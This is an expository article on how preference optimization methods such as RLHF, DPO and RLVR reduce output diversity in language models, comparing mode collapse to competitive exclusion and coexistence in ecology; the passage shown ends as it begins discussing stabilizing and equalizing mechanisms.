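# Ecological coexistence theory and the loss of output diversity in preference optimization

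## What preference optimization does and how output diversity is measured

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model so that it more often produces responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. It usually follows training on a large body of text and on examples of good answers. It makes models more useful but also tends to narrow what they produce. When a prompt has many acceptable answers, the optimized model often repeats the same few, which researchers call mode collapse. Kinds of answer that only a minority of people favour can almost disappear.

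In ecology, coexistence theory sets out when species competing for the same food or space can persist together and when one displaces the rest. Training resembles this competition exactly in one respect. The probabilities of the different kinds of answer must sum to one, so one kind can become more likely only if others become less likely. No single published work appears to apply all of coexistence theory to preference optimization, so any link between the two fields made here without a named source is an inference rather than an established result.

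### From human choices to a trained policy

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of prompts with many valid answers, includes the request "List a capital city in Africa". Cairo, Nairobi, Accra and Dakar are all good answers, as are about fifty others. A language model responds by sampling. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token, and repeats. It therefore gives each prompt x a probability distribution over whole responses y. This distribution, written π(y|x), is called the policy.

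Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model already trained on example answers, called the reference policy, π_ref. Developers sample pairs of responses from this model, and human raters pick the better response in each pair. Suppose one response is Cairo and the other is Nairobi, and raters pick Cairo 60% of the time, perhaps only because it is more familiar.

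The next step turns such choices into scores. A reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, assigns each response a reward r. The Bradley-Terry formula links rewards to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the average of −log σ(r_w − r_l) over the recorded pairs, where w marks the response that the rater chose and l the other. This loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A 60–40 split gives Cairo a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and an even split gives no lead. The gap is the same whether every rater chooses Cairo 60% of the time or 60% of raters always choose Cairo and 40% always choose Nairobi. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the formula also assumes that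 someone who prefers A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C, an assumption that real preferences sometimes violate.

With the reward model in place, developers train the policy to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty, which is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference policy. This divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it maintains diversity by preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. How well it maintains diversity depends on how large β is relative to the differences in reward between responses.

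The usual algorithm for this last step, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples responses from the current policy, scores them and shifts probability toward those that beat expectations. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues observed that at the optimum of the penalized objective the reward equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference of two rewards. Developers can therefore substitute the policy itself into the formula and minimize

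−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

directly on the recorded pairs. Because those pairs form a fixed dataset, plain DPO involves no fresh samples from the changing policy, and this sets it apart from PPO.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, keeps the fresh samples and simplifies the scoring. For each prompt it draws a group of K responses, scores them all, and computes for each response i an advantage:

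A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage raises the probability of a response and a negative one lowers it. GRPO saves memory by omitting the additional network that PPO needs to predict the expected reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt, because a response's advantage depends entirely on the other responses to the same prompt. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question.

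### When a program replaces the raters

Some tasks don't need a rater. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant of RLHF that replaces the reward model with a checking function. A correct response earns a fixed reward and any other response earns zero. The typical tasks are mathematics problems with known answers, but RLVR could also be used for the African capitals, since a program could look up each response in a list. RLVR determines where the reward comes from, so it still needs a method for updating the policy. That method is often GRPO, though Shao and colleagues first ran GRPO with a learned reward model.

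Suppose a group of four responses contains Cairo twice, Nairobi once and Lagos once. Lagos is not a capital, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Each correct response gets an advantage of about +0.58, and Lagos gets −1.73. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) note in *Rewarding the Unlikely* that only the KL term moves the policy in that case.

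Raters produce a reward gap between Cairo and Nairobi, but the checker rewards both equally. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) states that the RLVR objective is the total probability of correct responses, so a policy that always answers Cairo and one that spreads its answers evenly over every capital both reach the maximum. A KL penalty does distinguish between them, but it is optional in RLVR, and Lochab and colleagues set its coefficient β to zero throughout their analysis and experiments. Concentration can therefore result from the rewards themselves under human preferences, while under RLVR it must have another cause, such as randomness in sampling and updating. Much of the most precise evidence on lost diversity comes from RLVR, where a program can classify every answer, and it does not automatically apply to training on human choices.

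### What counts as a different answer

A mode is a group of responses that count as the same answer, approach or style. For example, "Cairo", "Cairo, Egypt" and "One example is Cairo, on the Nile" are different strings that give the same answer. A mode's share is the total probability that the policy gives to the group. The measured diversity depends on how researchers choose to divide responses into modes.

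For open-ended prompts, Zhang and colleagues count two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one mode. The team labelled 1,100 pairs of responses this way and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs, so mode counts on such prompts are quite noisy. Standard measures based on word overlap or on the similarity of embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) did worse, because they can count a paraphrase as different and miss a real difference in content.

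d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid the classifier by choosing tasks in which the checking program also identifies the mode. One task in their benchmark, ModeBench, is to make 18 from the numbers 3, 6 and 9. The program treats 3 + 6 + 9 and 6 + 3 + 9 as the same solution and 6 × 9 / 3 as another. This is cheap and exact, but it only works where a program can settle what a solution is. Even there the boundary is a choice. When the team repeated its analysis with coarser modes most effects persisted, though results on its Python task were more sensitive to the definition.

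Token-level entropy, the usual measure of variety among tokens, is a poor substitute for a measure of variety among modes. To compute it, one takes −Σ p(v) log p(v) over the possible next tokens v at each step of a response, then averages over steps and responses. A high value means that the model often spread its probability across several possible next tokens. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with the same formula applied to final answers, using 32 responses per mathematics question. In ProRL, a small model after long RLVR training, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, so the model reached a narrower range of answers through less predictable wording. Of two other models with a common starting point, the one with lower token entropy had the higher answer entropy. The fall in ProRL's answer entropy is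 not necessarily a loss, since the measure includes wrong answers and accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% over the same training. On a question with one right answer, a developer may want answer entropy to fall.

### Measures of diversity on one example

An invented example shows how the measures differ. Before training, the policy gives 10% each to Cairo, Nairobi, Accra and Dakar and 60% to wrong answers. After training, it gives 80% to Cairo, 5% to each of the other three capitals and 5% to wrong answers. Let P be the total probability of a correct answer and qᵢ be capital i's share of P, so the qᵢ sum to one.

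The most common measure in work on RLVR is pass@K, the probability that at least one of K sampled responses is correct:

pass@K = 1 − (1 − P)^K.

This K is a number of attempts at evaluation and need not equal the group size in training. A related measure is the expected number of distinct correct answers among K samples:

distinct@K = Σ [1 − (1 − P·qᵢ)^K].

Entropy over the correct modes is H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ. The last measure, which d'Aliberti and colleagues call pairwise correct-mode diversity, is the chance that two randomly drawn correct answers belong to different modes:

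D = 1 − Σ qᵢ².

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a correct answer, P | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| pass@4 | 0.87 | above 0.999 |
| distinct@4 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| distinct@10 | 2.61 | 2.20 |
| Entropy over correct modes, H | 1.39 | 0.61 |
| Chance that two correct answers differ, D | 0.75 | 0.28 |

Pass@4 rose even though three of the four capitals lost half their probability. The formula for pass@K contains P but none of the qᵢ, so any training that makes correct answers more frequent raises pass@K on that prompt, however the correct answers divide among modes. The count of distinct answers depends on both accuracy and the spread across modes. Training raises the count with four samples, because the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of diversity, but lowers it with ten, because the policy before training then has enough attempts to produce its wider range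 of answers. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that accuracy and diversity also diverge in real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had near-perfect pass@8 on all five ModeBench tasks, while much weaker models had higher pairwise diversity.

Pass@K averaged over many questions can also fall at large K, as Wu and colleagues observed when RLVR made rare successes on some questions even rarer. A fall in pass@K is therefore evidence that training has made some solutions too rare to find in K samples, but a rise does not show that the model still produces the alternatives.

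Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that with a limited number of samples, inserting the observed success rate into the pass@K formula gives values that are consistently too low. They instead draw n responses, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n−c, K)/C(n, K), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two correct responses out of ten, this gives 0.67 for K = 4, against 0.59 from the simple formula. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the n responses must be independent draws for the same prompt. For pairwise diversity, d'Aliberti and colleagues also count pairs without replacement, so the measure is undefined when a prompt has fewer than two correct responses. A comparison before and after training may therefore cover different sets of prompts if the model almost never succeeds on some of them.

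Ecologists know D as the Gini-Simpson index, with species in place of modes. Jost, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), argues that neither it nor entropy is itself a diversity. A community of sixteen equally common species is by any ordinary standard twice as diverse as one of eight, yet its entropy in bits is 4 against 3, and its Gini-Simpson index is 0.94 against 0.88. Jost's solution is to ask how many equally common species would produce the observed value. The answer is the effective number of species, or here of modes:

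from entropy, exp(H); from the Gini-Simpson index, 1 / (1 − D) = 1 / Σ qᵢ².

Both formulas give four effective modes for the policy before training. After training, the entropy formula gives 1.8 and the Gini-Simpson formula gives 1.4. The results differ because squaring the shares gives extra weight to common modes, while entropy weights each mode by its frequency.

The difference matters for behaviours that few people favour. If a policy has three correct modes with shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, and the large mode absorbs one of the small ones, the effective number of modes by the Gini-Simpson formula falls only from 1.23 to 1.10. An aggregate index can therefore change little while a minority-favoured answer disappears, so anyone concerned about that answer has to track its share directly.

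A claim that a mode has disappeared also needs to state how many responses were sampled. Wu and colleagues note that a language model ordinarily gives some positive probability to every response that its generation rules permit, so no mode's share falls to exactly zero. A mode with a share of 0.1% has less than a 1% chance of appearing in eight responses and a 63% chance of appearing in a thousand.

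## How much diversity is lost, and at which training stage

Diversity loss is easiest to measure when a program can recognize each mode. The most thorough such measurements come from ModeBench (d'Aliberti et al., October 2026), but they concern RLVR rather than human preferences. Studies of open-ended text, where human preferences matter more, give rougher numbers that mostly show the same trend. Comparisons of successive training checkpoints show that much of the loss can happen before preference optimization begins.

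### Collapse on tasks with checkable modes

ModeBench covers five domains. The last column gives averages for the easiest of its difficulty levels.

| Domain | Task | What defines a mode | Known modes per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Complete a colouring in which no two connected points share a colour | The colouring | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Reach a target from given numbers | The calculation, ignoring the order of sums and products | 4.5 |
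| Python | Write a function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The four divisors | 229 |
| MathIR | Choose steps from a menu to solve an equation | The sequence of intermediate equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that meet nutritional targets | The set of ingredients | 18 |

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on each domain with three RLVR methods: GRPO; Dr.GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the group's standard deviation; and MaxRL, which gives correct answers more weight when they are rare. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the trained models on 128 new problems. Pairwise diversity among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and domain. In the Python domain, the model could solve 73 of the 128 problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after Dr.GRPO.

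Smaller models can lose even more. With GRPO and Dr.GRPO, the average number of correct modes beyond the first in eight responses fell by 98–99% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 42–72% in Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-1B. Success rates did not consistently fall, so a general decline in ability does not explain the loss. In the Python domain, eight responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B initially contained 7.99 different strings on average. By the end of Dr.GRPO training, all eight were identical on every problem in all five runs. Diversity also fell in all 30 Dr.GRPO runs across the three models when measured on 64 new responses per problem in graph colouring and PantryPlan, so small samples do not explain the pattern either.

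D'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven leading models of 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the four domains other than Python, each model solved at least 97.5% of the problems within eight attempts, but those eight attempts contained on average only 1.35 to 2.26 distinct correct solutions, depending on the model and the difficulty. On the hardest graph problems in this test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a correct colouring in all 1,024 attempts, but 95% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. If the answers had been spread evenly over the valid colourings, about 19% of pairs would have been identical. The models were measured only after training, so the results show how concentrated their outputs are, but not how much diversity training removed.

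Drawing more samples recovered few of the missing solutions. The team drew 512 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol to each of 480 problems. Depending on difficulty, graph colouring yielded 1.7 to 2.6 distinct solutions on average, MathIR 1.0 to 1.9, and Python 1.3 to 3.8 out of the several hundred that exist. Only PantryPlan kept producing new solutions at a useful rate, yielding 4.9 to 6.9, of which the last 256 draws added about 0.6. A solution that makes up 1% of the model's responses has a 99.4% chance of appearing in 512 draws, so most of the missing solutions are probably much rarer than that.

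Part of the concentration comes from the prompt. ModeBench's instructions for MathIR include guidance on the order of operations. When the team removed it, the average number of distinct solutions among eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol rose by almost one. The small models the team trained on ModeBench produced a single solution with either wording. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, also had little effect on them. At temperatures from 0.5 to 2, the pairwise diversity of Qwen2.5-0.5B after Dr.GRPO never exceeded 0.021 in the four domains where the team could measure it. Changing the training can help more. Re:Max, a method from the same paper that replays stored solutions, raised both accuracy and diversity.

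### Concentration in open-ended text

Researchers can't write a program that settles what counts as a different story or opinion, so they compare models with people or rely on embeddings and labels. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) examined whether models can stand in for a population of people who think differently. In the human experiment they used for comparison, participants saw a word such as "chalk" or "obligation" and picked the colour they most associated with it from 88 options. Each participant did this twice per word, which makes it possible to separate differences between people from variation in one person's answers.

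The researchers simulated individuals by varying the temperature or the prompt of ten open models. The human population scored 15.82 on their measure of heterogeneity, and every model scored well below that. Models trained on human or AI preferences were about as heterogeneous as their counterparts without such training, or less so, except for the Gemma models when the researchers varied temperature. A second task asked for similarity judgments, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Only a few models reached the human level, and none of those had gone through preference training. These results are evidence about preference training rather than RLVR. Preference training does not fully explain the low diversity, since most models without it also fell short of people.

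Different models can also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured the embedding similarity between responses, which was between 0.1 and 0.2 for randomly paired responses. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. For responses from two different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

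Those scores overstate how often the ideas coincide. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that two answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format, which raises their similarity score even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20–32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. Neither team measured how similar people's answers to these prompts would be, so we don't know how much of the convergence is specific to language models.

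Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled the content of 750 metaphors about time from 15 recent models. River metaphors dominated, appearing in 80.5% of the responses, followed by a long tail of 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. The most common of these, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%. Much of this variety came from responses that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, the effective number of modes was only 1.86. Time was one of the least diverse of the twelve topics they tried, so responses on other topics would probably be less concentrated. Prompting for variety raised measured diversity.

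ModeBench results suggest that models do not all settle on the same answer. For each of the 21 pairs of leading models, d'Aliberti and colleagues pooled four responses from each model. Every pool contained more distinct solutions (modes) than eight responses from one of the two models did on average, but only by 0.12 to 0.27 modes.

Methods that protect one kind of diversity can fail to protect another. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) looks at the emotional arcs of stories and the types of opening they use, two features that measures based on words or embeddings can miss. Both still collapsed in models trained with techniques meant to preserve diversity. A preliminary diagnosis is that the models learned to exploit implicit signals in the preferences, which training then amplified.

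### The dispute over RLHF

Early discussion blamed RLHF for mode collapse, partly because people mistakenly thought one model had been trained with it. A 2022 forum post called "Mysteries of mode collapse" reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, and suggested a possible connection with RLHF. It later emerged that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples.

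*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a 2023 reply from researchers at the company Conjecture, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model did not show the preference for 97. Across several prompts, the base model, before any fine-tuning, did not consistently have the highest entropy. The researchers argued that this made sense because the KL penalty in RLHF limits how far entropy can move from that of the starting model, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

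Commenters doubted that next-token entropy was the right measure, since a model can have high entropy at every step and still end every story with a wedding party. One commenter found the poems of text-davinci-003 much more uniform than those of text-davinci-002, and much harder to steer away from rhyme. The reply itself acknowledged that OpenAI's later report on GPT-4 described an RLHF model with lower entropy. Outsiders could not settle the matter by comparing OpenAI's models, because few details of their training were available.

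*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured a series of models after each step of a training pipeline. Supervised fine-tuning, the training on example answers that usually precedes preference optimization, and the reward-based step had different effects on the diversity of token predictions and on the diversity of finished outputs. The stage that appears responsible for the loss can therefore depend on which kind of diversity a researcher measures.

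According to *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made outputs less diverse than supervised fine-tuning did. That result supports the suspicion about RLHF, but comparing those two stages doesn't show how much diversity fine-tuning had already removed.

### Loss before preference optimization

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's output without any preference training. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) trained three models from scratch and then fine-tuned them on example answers. To measure diversity, they had the models write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes, and the researchers averaged the entropy of those labels.

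| Model size (parameters) | Entropy before fine-tuning | Entropy after fine-tuning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 1.38 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 1.83 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 1.68 |

Springer and colleagues conclude that larger models lose more diversity. The evidence from these three models is weak, since the loss grew from the smallest model to the middle one and then shrank a little. They found a clearer trend in the released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger finished models mostly wrote less varied ones. But they compared only the base and finished models, so the results don't show whether supervised fine-tuning causes this trend.

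The cause of the narrowing is clearer. Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for matching its examples, including how narrow they are. The researchers fine-tuned the largest of their own models on sets of about 200,000 short stories, with 5, 14 or 48 topics per set. The model wrote about fewer topics after training on sets that contained fewer. In separate experiments, more fine-tuning examples also reduced diversity. The team's remedy, annotation-anchored training, is meant to keep the earlier distribution of topics while changing how the model writes about them.

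### How the stages divide the loss

Researchers can follow a fully open model through its whole training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, from mathematics to creative writing. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and measured the average embedding distance between them. The Think and Instruct versions went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR, in that order. Think's fine-tuning data came from two teacher models, and Instruct's came from a broader set of sources. The RL-Zero versions skipped the first two stages.

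Li and colleagues followed a larger, 32-billion-parameter OLMo model through the same three stages. They gave it the openings of published short stories and measured how much the style varied among five continuations of each opening. The table gives the diversity remaining after each stage as a percentage of the base model's. The last row uses a different measure from the others, so only its pattern across the stages is comparable with theirs.

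| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | not used | not used | 93 |
| OLMo 32B, story continuations | 83 | 37–43 | 37–43 |

The Think model lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, which left little for DPO to remove. The Instruct model still had 62% of its diversity when DPO began, and DPO removed more than a third of that. In the 32-billion-parameter model, DPO removed about half of what remained. DPO can therefore cause a large loss, but the size of the loss depends on earlier training. These results do not isolate the effect of human preferences, because the DPO data for Instruct included pairs that GPT models had judged.

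Supervised fine-tuning does not always reduce diversity. Olmo's Instruct fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had 38% of the base model's diversity. Training on Instruct's broader data raised this to 62%. This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that output diversity follows the variety of the training examples, although retraining an already collapsed model may itself affect diversity.

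The fiction results need two qualifications. Li and colleagues gave the base model only the opening of a story, but gave the later models an instruction to continue it as well. The fall in diversity at supervised fine-tuning therefore combines the effects of training and of a different prompt, while the larger fall at DPO came with no such change in prompt. The base model is also a questionable standard, because with openings from *The New Yorker* its style varied about six times as much from story to story as that of the human originals. Supervised fine-tuning brought this variation down to 0.84 of the human level and DPO to 0.49, but the style itself moved further from human writing at both stages.

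Some of the lost diversity consists of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurement using only correct answers on six tasks with checkable results. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained. The figure was 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP (basic Python problems), and less than 10% for HumanEval (another programming test).

In the table, RLVR seems to reduce diversity very little, which appears to conflict with the ModeBench results. This is probably because the table averages over many tasks that the reward did not cover. In creative writing, the RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, but their stories won only about half of the comparisons with the base model's, so training had apparently changed little. ModeBench, by contrast, tests a model on the kind of problem it trained on and counts only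 correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that Instruct's RLVR stage alone removed diversity equal to 37% of the base model's.

Preference optimization is thus one of several causes of lost diversity, and a theory of how modes compete during it can explain only part of the loss. Earlier losses still affect that competition, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model, whose distribution may already be narrow. Even a very large β cannot bring back a mode that fine-tuning has made rare. In ecological terms, supervised fine-tuning sets the initial abundances, and some species may be close to extinction before preference optimization starts.

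## How ecologists explain exclusion and coexistence

Whether a species that has become rare recovers or dies out depends on how well it competes on average and on whether being rare reduces the competition it faces. Modern coexistence theory, developed largely by the ecologist Peter Chesson, quantifies both factors.

### How many species can share a resource

In 1934 the biologist Georgy Gause described experiments with two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. He grew them together, with fresh water every day and a constant supply of food. *P. caudatum* took the lead at first, but *P. aurelia* recovered and drove it extinct. Under different food and water conditions, *P. caudatum* could survive. In 1960 Garrett Hardin summarized the principle behind such results, called competitive exclusion, as "complete competitors cannot coexist". When species depend on the same limiting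 factor, only the best competitor remains.

Hardin's phrase doesn't specify how much two species must differ. A more precise rule uses the number of limiting factors. The review *Chesson's coexistence theory* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump, 2018) defines a limiting factor as any variable that affects population growth and in turn depends on the species' abundances. Food and nest sites are limiting factors. So are predators, because their numbers respond to their prey. The weather usually isn't one, because it affects the species without responding to them.

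In the review's simplest example, two species compete for nest sites. The per-capita growth rate of species j, meaning the rate of change of the logarithm of its abundance, is

r_j = b_j F − m_j,

where F is the fraction of sites that are empty, b_j is the species' birth rate and m_j its death rate. The population stops changing when F = m_j/b_j. Suppose species 1 has b = 2 and m = 0.5, while species 2 has b = 1.5 and m = 0.6. Species 1 can then keep growing until only 25% of sites are empty, but species 2 needs 40%. Once species 1 has filled three quarters of the sites, species 2 has a growth rate of −0.225 and declines to extinction. Both could persist at equilibrium only if their ratios of deaths to births were exactly equal.

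The same reasoning extends to several factors. With two resources, each species has a line of resource levels at which its population neither grows nor shrinks. Two such lines can cross at a point, but a third will almost never pass through it, as Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024) explain in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*. The number of species that persist at equilibrium therefore cannot exceed the number of independent limiting factors, though it can be lower.

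Natural communities often seem to exceed the limit. In 1961 the ecologist G. E. Hutchinson asked how dozens of species of plankton could live in one lake with only a few limiting nutrients, a puzzle now known as the paradox of the plankton. *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* (Kang, Niu and Wang, 2024) describes laboratory cases in which two species of beetle lived on the same flour for more than two years and two species of fly shared one resource in a bottle for over 40 weeks. Kang and colleagues regard both cases as violations of the rule, but they count only resources, and a community can have more limiting factors than foods. For example, one species of bacteria may excrete a substance that another eats, so a single sugar can support both. If the excreted substance counts as a second resource, the rule holds. The rule also applies only at equilibrium, so a community whose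 conditions keep changing may hold more species.

### Invasion in the two-species model

The Lotka-Volterra model describes competition without specifying what the species compete for. In the notation of Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), from *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, the per-capita growth rates of two species with abundances N1 and N2 are

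(1/N1) dN1/dt = r1 (1 − α11 N1 − α12 N2)

(1/N2) dN2/dt = r2 (1 − α21 N1 − α22 N2).

Here r1 and r2 are the growth rates of species 1 and 2 without competition. The coefficient α12 measures how much each individual of species 2 slows the growth of species 1, and α11 measures how much each individual of species 1 slows the growth of its own species.

To find out whether species 1 can recover from rarity, one supposes that it is almost absent and that species 2 has settled at its equilibrium. With N1 near zero, species 2 stops growing at N2 = 1/α22. Putting these values into the equation for species 1 gives its invasion growth rate, the per-capita growth rate of a very rare species when the others are established. The same steps with the roles exchanged give the rate for species 2:

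invasion growth rate of species 1 = r1 (1 − α12/α22)

invasion growth rate of species 2 = r2 (1 − α21/α11).

Both are positive when α12 < α22 and α21 < α11, that is, when each species limits itself more than it limits its competitor. In this two-species model, the species coexist stably if and only if this condition holds.

Ecologists often express the condition through niche overlap, ρ, and the fitness ratio, κ1/κ2:

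ρ = √(α12 α21 / (α11 α22))

κ1/κ2 = √(α21 α22 / (α11 α12)).

Niche overlap is an average (the geometric mean) of the two ratios in the invasion formulas, so it measures how strongly the species limit each other compared with how strongly they limit themselves. The fitness ratio shows which of them suffers less from the competition. Multiplying out the definitions gives α12/α22 = ρ · κ2/κ1 and α21/α11 = ρ · κ1/κ2. Species 1 can therefore invade when κ1/κ2 > ρ, and species 2 can invade when κ1/κ2 < 1/ρ. Coexistence requires both:

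ρ < κ1/κ2 < 1/ρ.

Chesson explains in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance* that a fitter species harms its competitor only to the extent that their niches overlap. So with an overlap of 2/3, for example, one species must be more than 1.5 times as fit as the other to exclude it.

The table gives four cases with α11 = α22 = 1. It shows each invasion growth rate as a fraction of the species' growth rate without competition.

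| Case | α12 | α21 | ρ | κ1/κ2 | 1/ρ | Invasion rate, species 1 | Invasion rate, species 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.15 | 1.44 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Exclusion | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.81 | 1.35 | 1.23 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Priority effect | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.83 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Neutrality | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

In the coexistence case, the abundances settle at about 0.77 and 0.38, so species 1, the fitter species, is twice as common as species 2 but does not take over. If r1 and r2 both equal r, species 1 outgrows species 2 by r(0.4 N2 − 0.2 N1). This difference is positive when species 1 makes up less than two thirds of the community and negative when it makes up more. This negative frequency dependence returns the community to the same mixture after a disturbance.

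In the exclusion case, the fitness ratio of 1.35 is above the upper limit of 1.23. Species 2 therefore declines whenever species 1 is established, and species 1 displaces it from any starting mixture of the two.

A priority effect occurs when neither species can invade the other, so the winner depends on which one gains an early lead. With equal values of r, species 1 outgrows species 2 by 0.2r(N1 − N2), so the more common species extends its lead, a pattern called positive frequency dependence. The overlap exceeds 1, so no fitness ratio permits stable coexistence. Competition for two resources can produce a priority effect when each species mainly depletes the resource that matters more to its competitor, because it can then hold the competitor back more than itself. According to Cui and colleagues, stable coexistence requires each species to have relatively more impact on the resource that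 matters more to its own growth. Toxins that harm a competitor more than the species that makes them can also produce a priority effect.

### Neutral drift

In the neutral case, individuals affect members of the other species exactly as they affect their own. Any mixture with N1 + N2 = 1 is an equilibrium, and a species that declines has no tendency to recover. Real populations are finite, and their members reproduce and die partly by chance, so the mixture changes at random until one species disappears. Ecologists call this neutral drift. In a closed community of fixed size, a species' expected share never changes, so its chance of eventually taking over equals its current share. A species that makes up 10% of the community has a 10% chance of taking over.

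The ecologist Stephen Hubbell built his neutral theory of biodiversity on this idea. Drift removes species, while immigration and the evolution of new species replace them. According to Chesson, neutral models reproduce the numbers of common and rare species in very diverse communities. Models in which species differ can produce some of the same patterns, so a match is only weak evidence that a community is neutral.

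Purves and Turnbull (2010), in *Different but equal*, argue that true neutrality is very unlikely. In their model, plants occupy a fixed number of sites, and when a plant dies, each species' chance of taking its site depends on how many seeds that species produces. A plant's fitness is the number of seeds it produces per year times its expected lifespan. A species that produces 100 seeds a year and lives 10 years is therefore exactly as fit as one that produces 50 a year and lives 20. Neutrality requires such trade-offs to balance almost perfectly across every species, because small advantages compound. If two species start with equal numbers and one grows 1% faster per generation, it will outnumber the other by about 21,000 to one after 1,000 generations. When Purves and Turnbull gave species random differences in performance, without any mechanism that favoured rare ones, all but a few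 species disappeared.

Drift can still matter in a community that is not neutral. Purves and Turnbull describe a tropical forest with fast-growing trees that colonize gaps and slower-growing trees that dominate later. After a disturbance, the forest can return to its usual mixture of the two types while the abundances of similar species within each type drift, so individual species can still be lost.

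### Stabilizing and equalizing mechanisms

In *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, Chesson (2000) distinguished two ways to promote coexistence. A stabilizing mechanism increases how much species limit themselves relative to how much they limit others, which helps whichever species becomes rare and lowers ρ in the two-species model. An equalizing mechanism narrows the difference in average fitness, bringing κ1/κ2 closer to 1.

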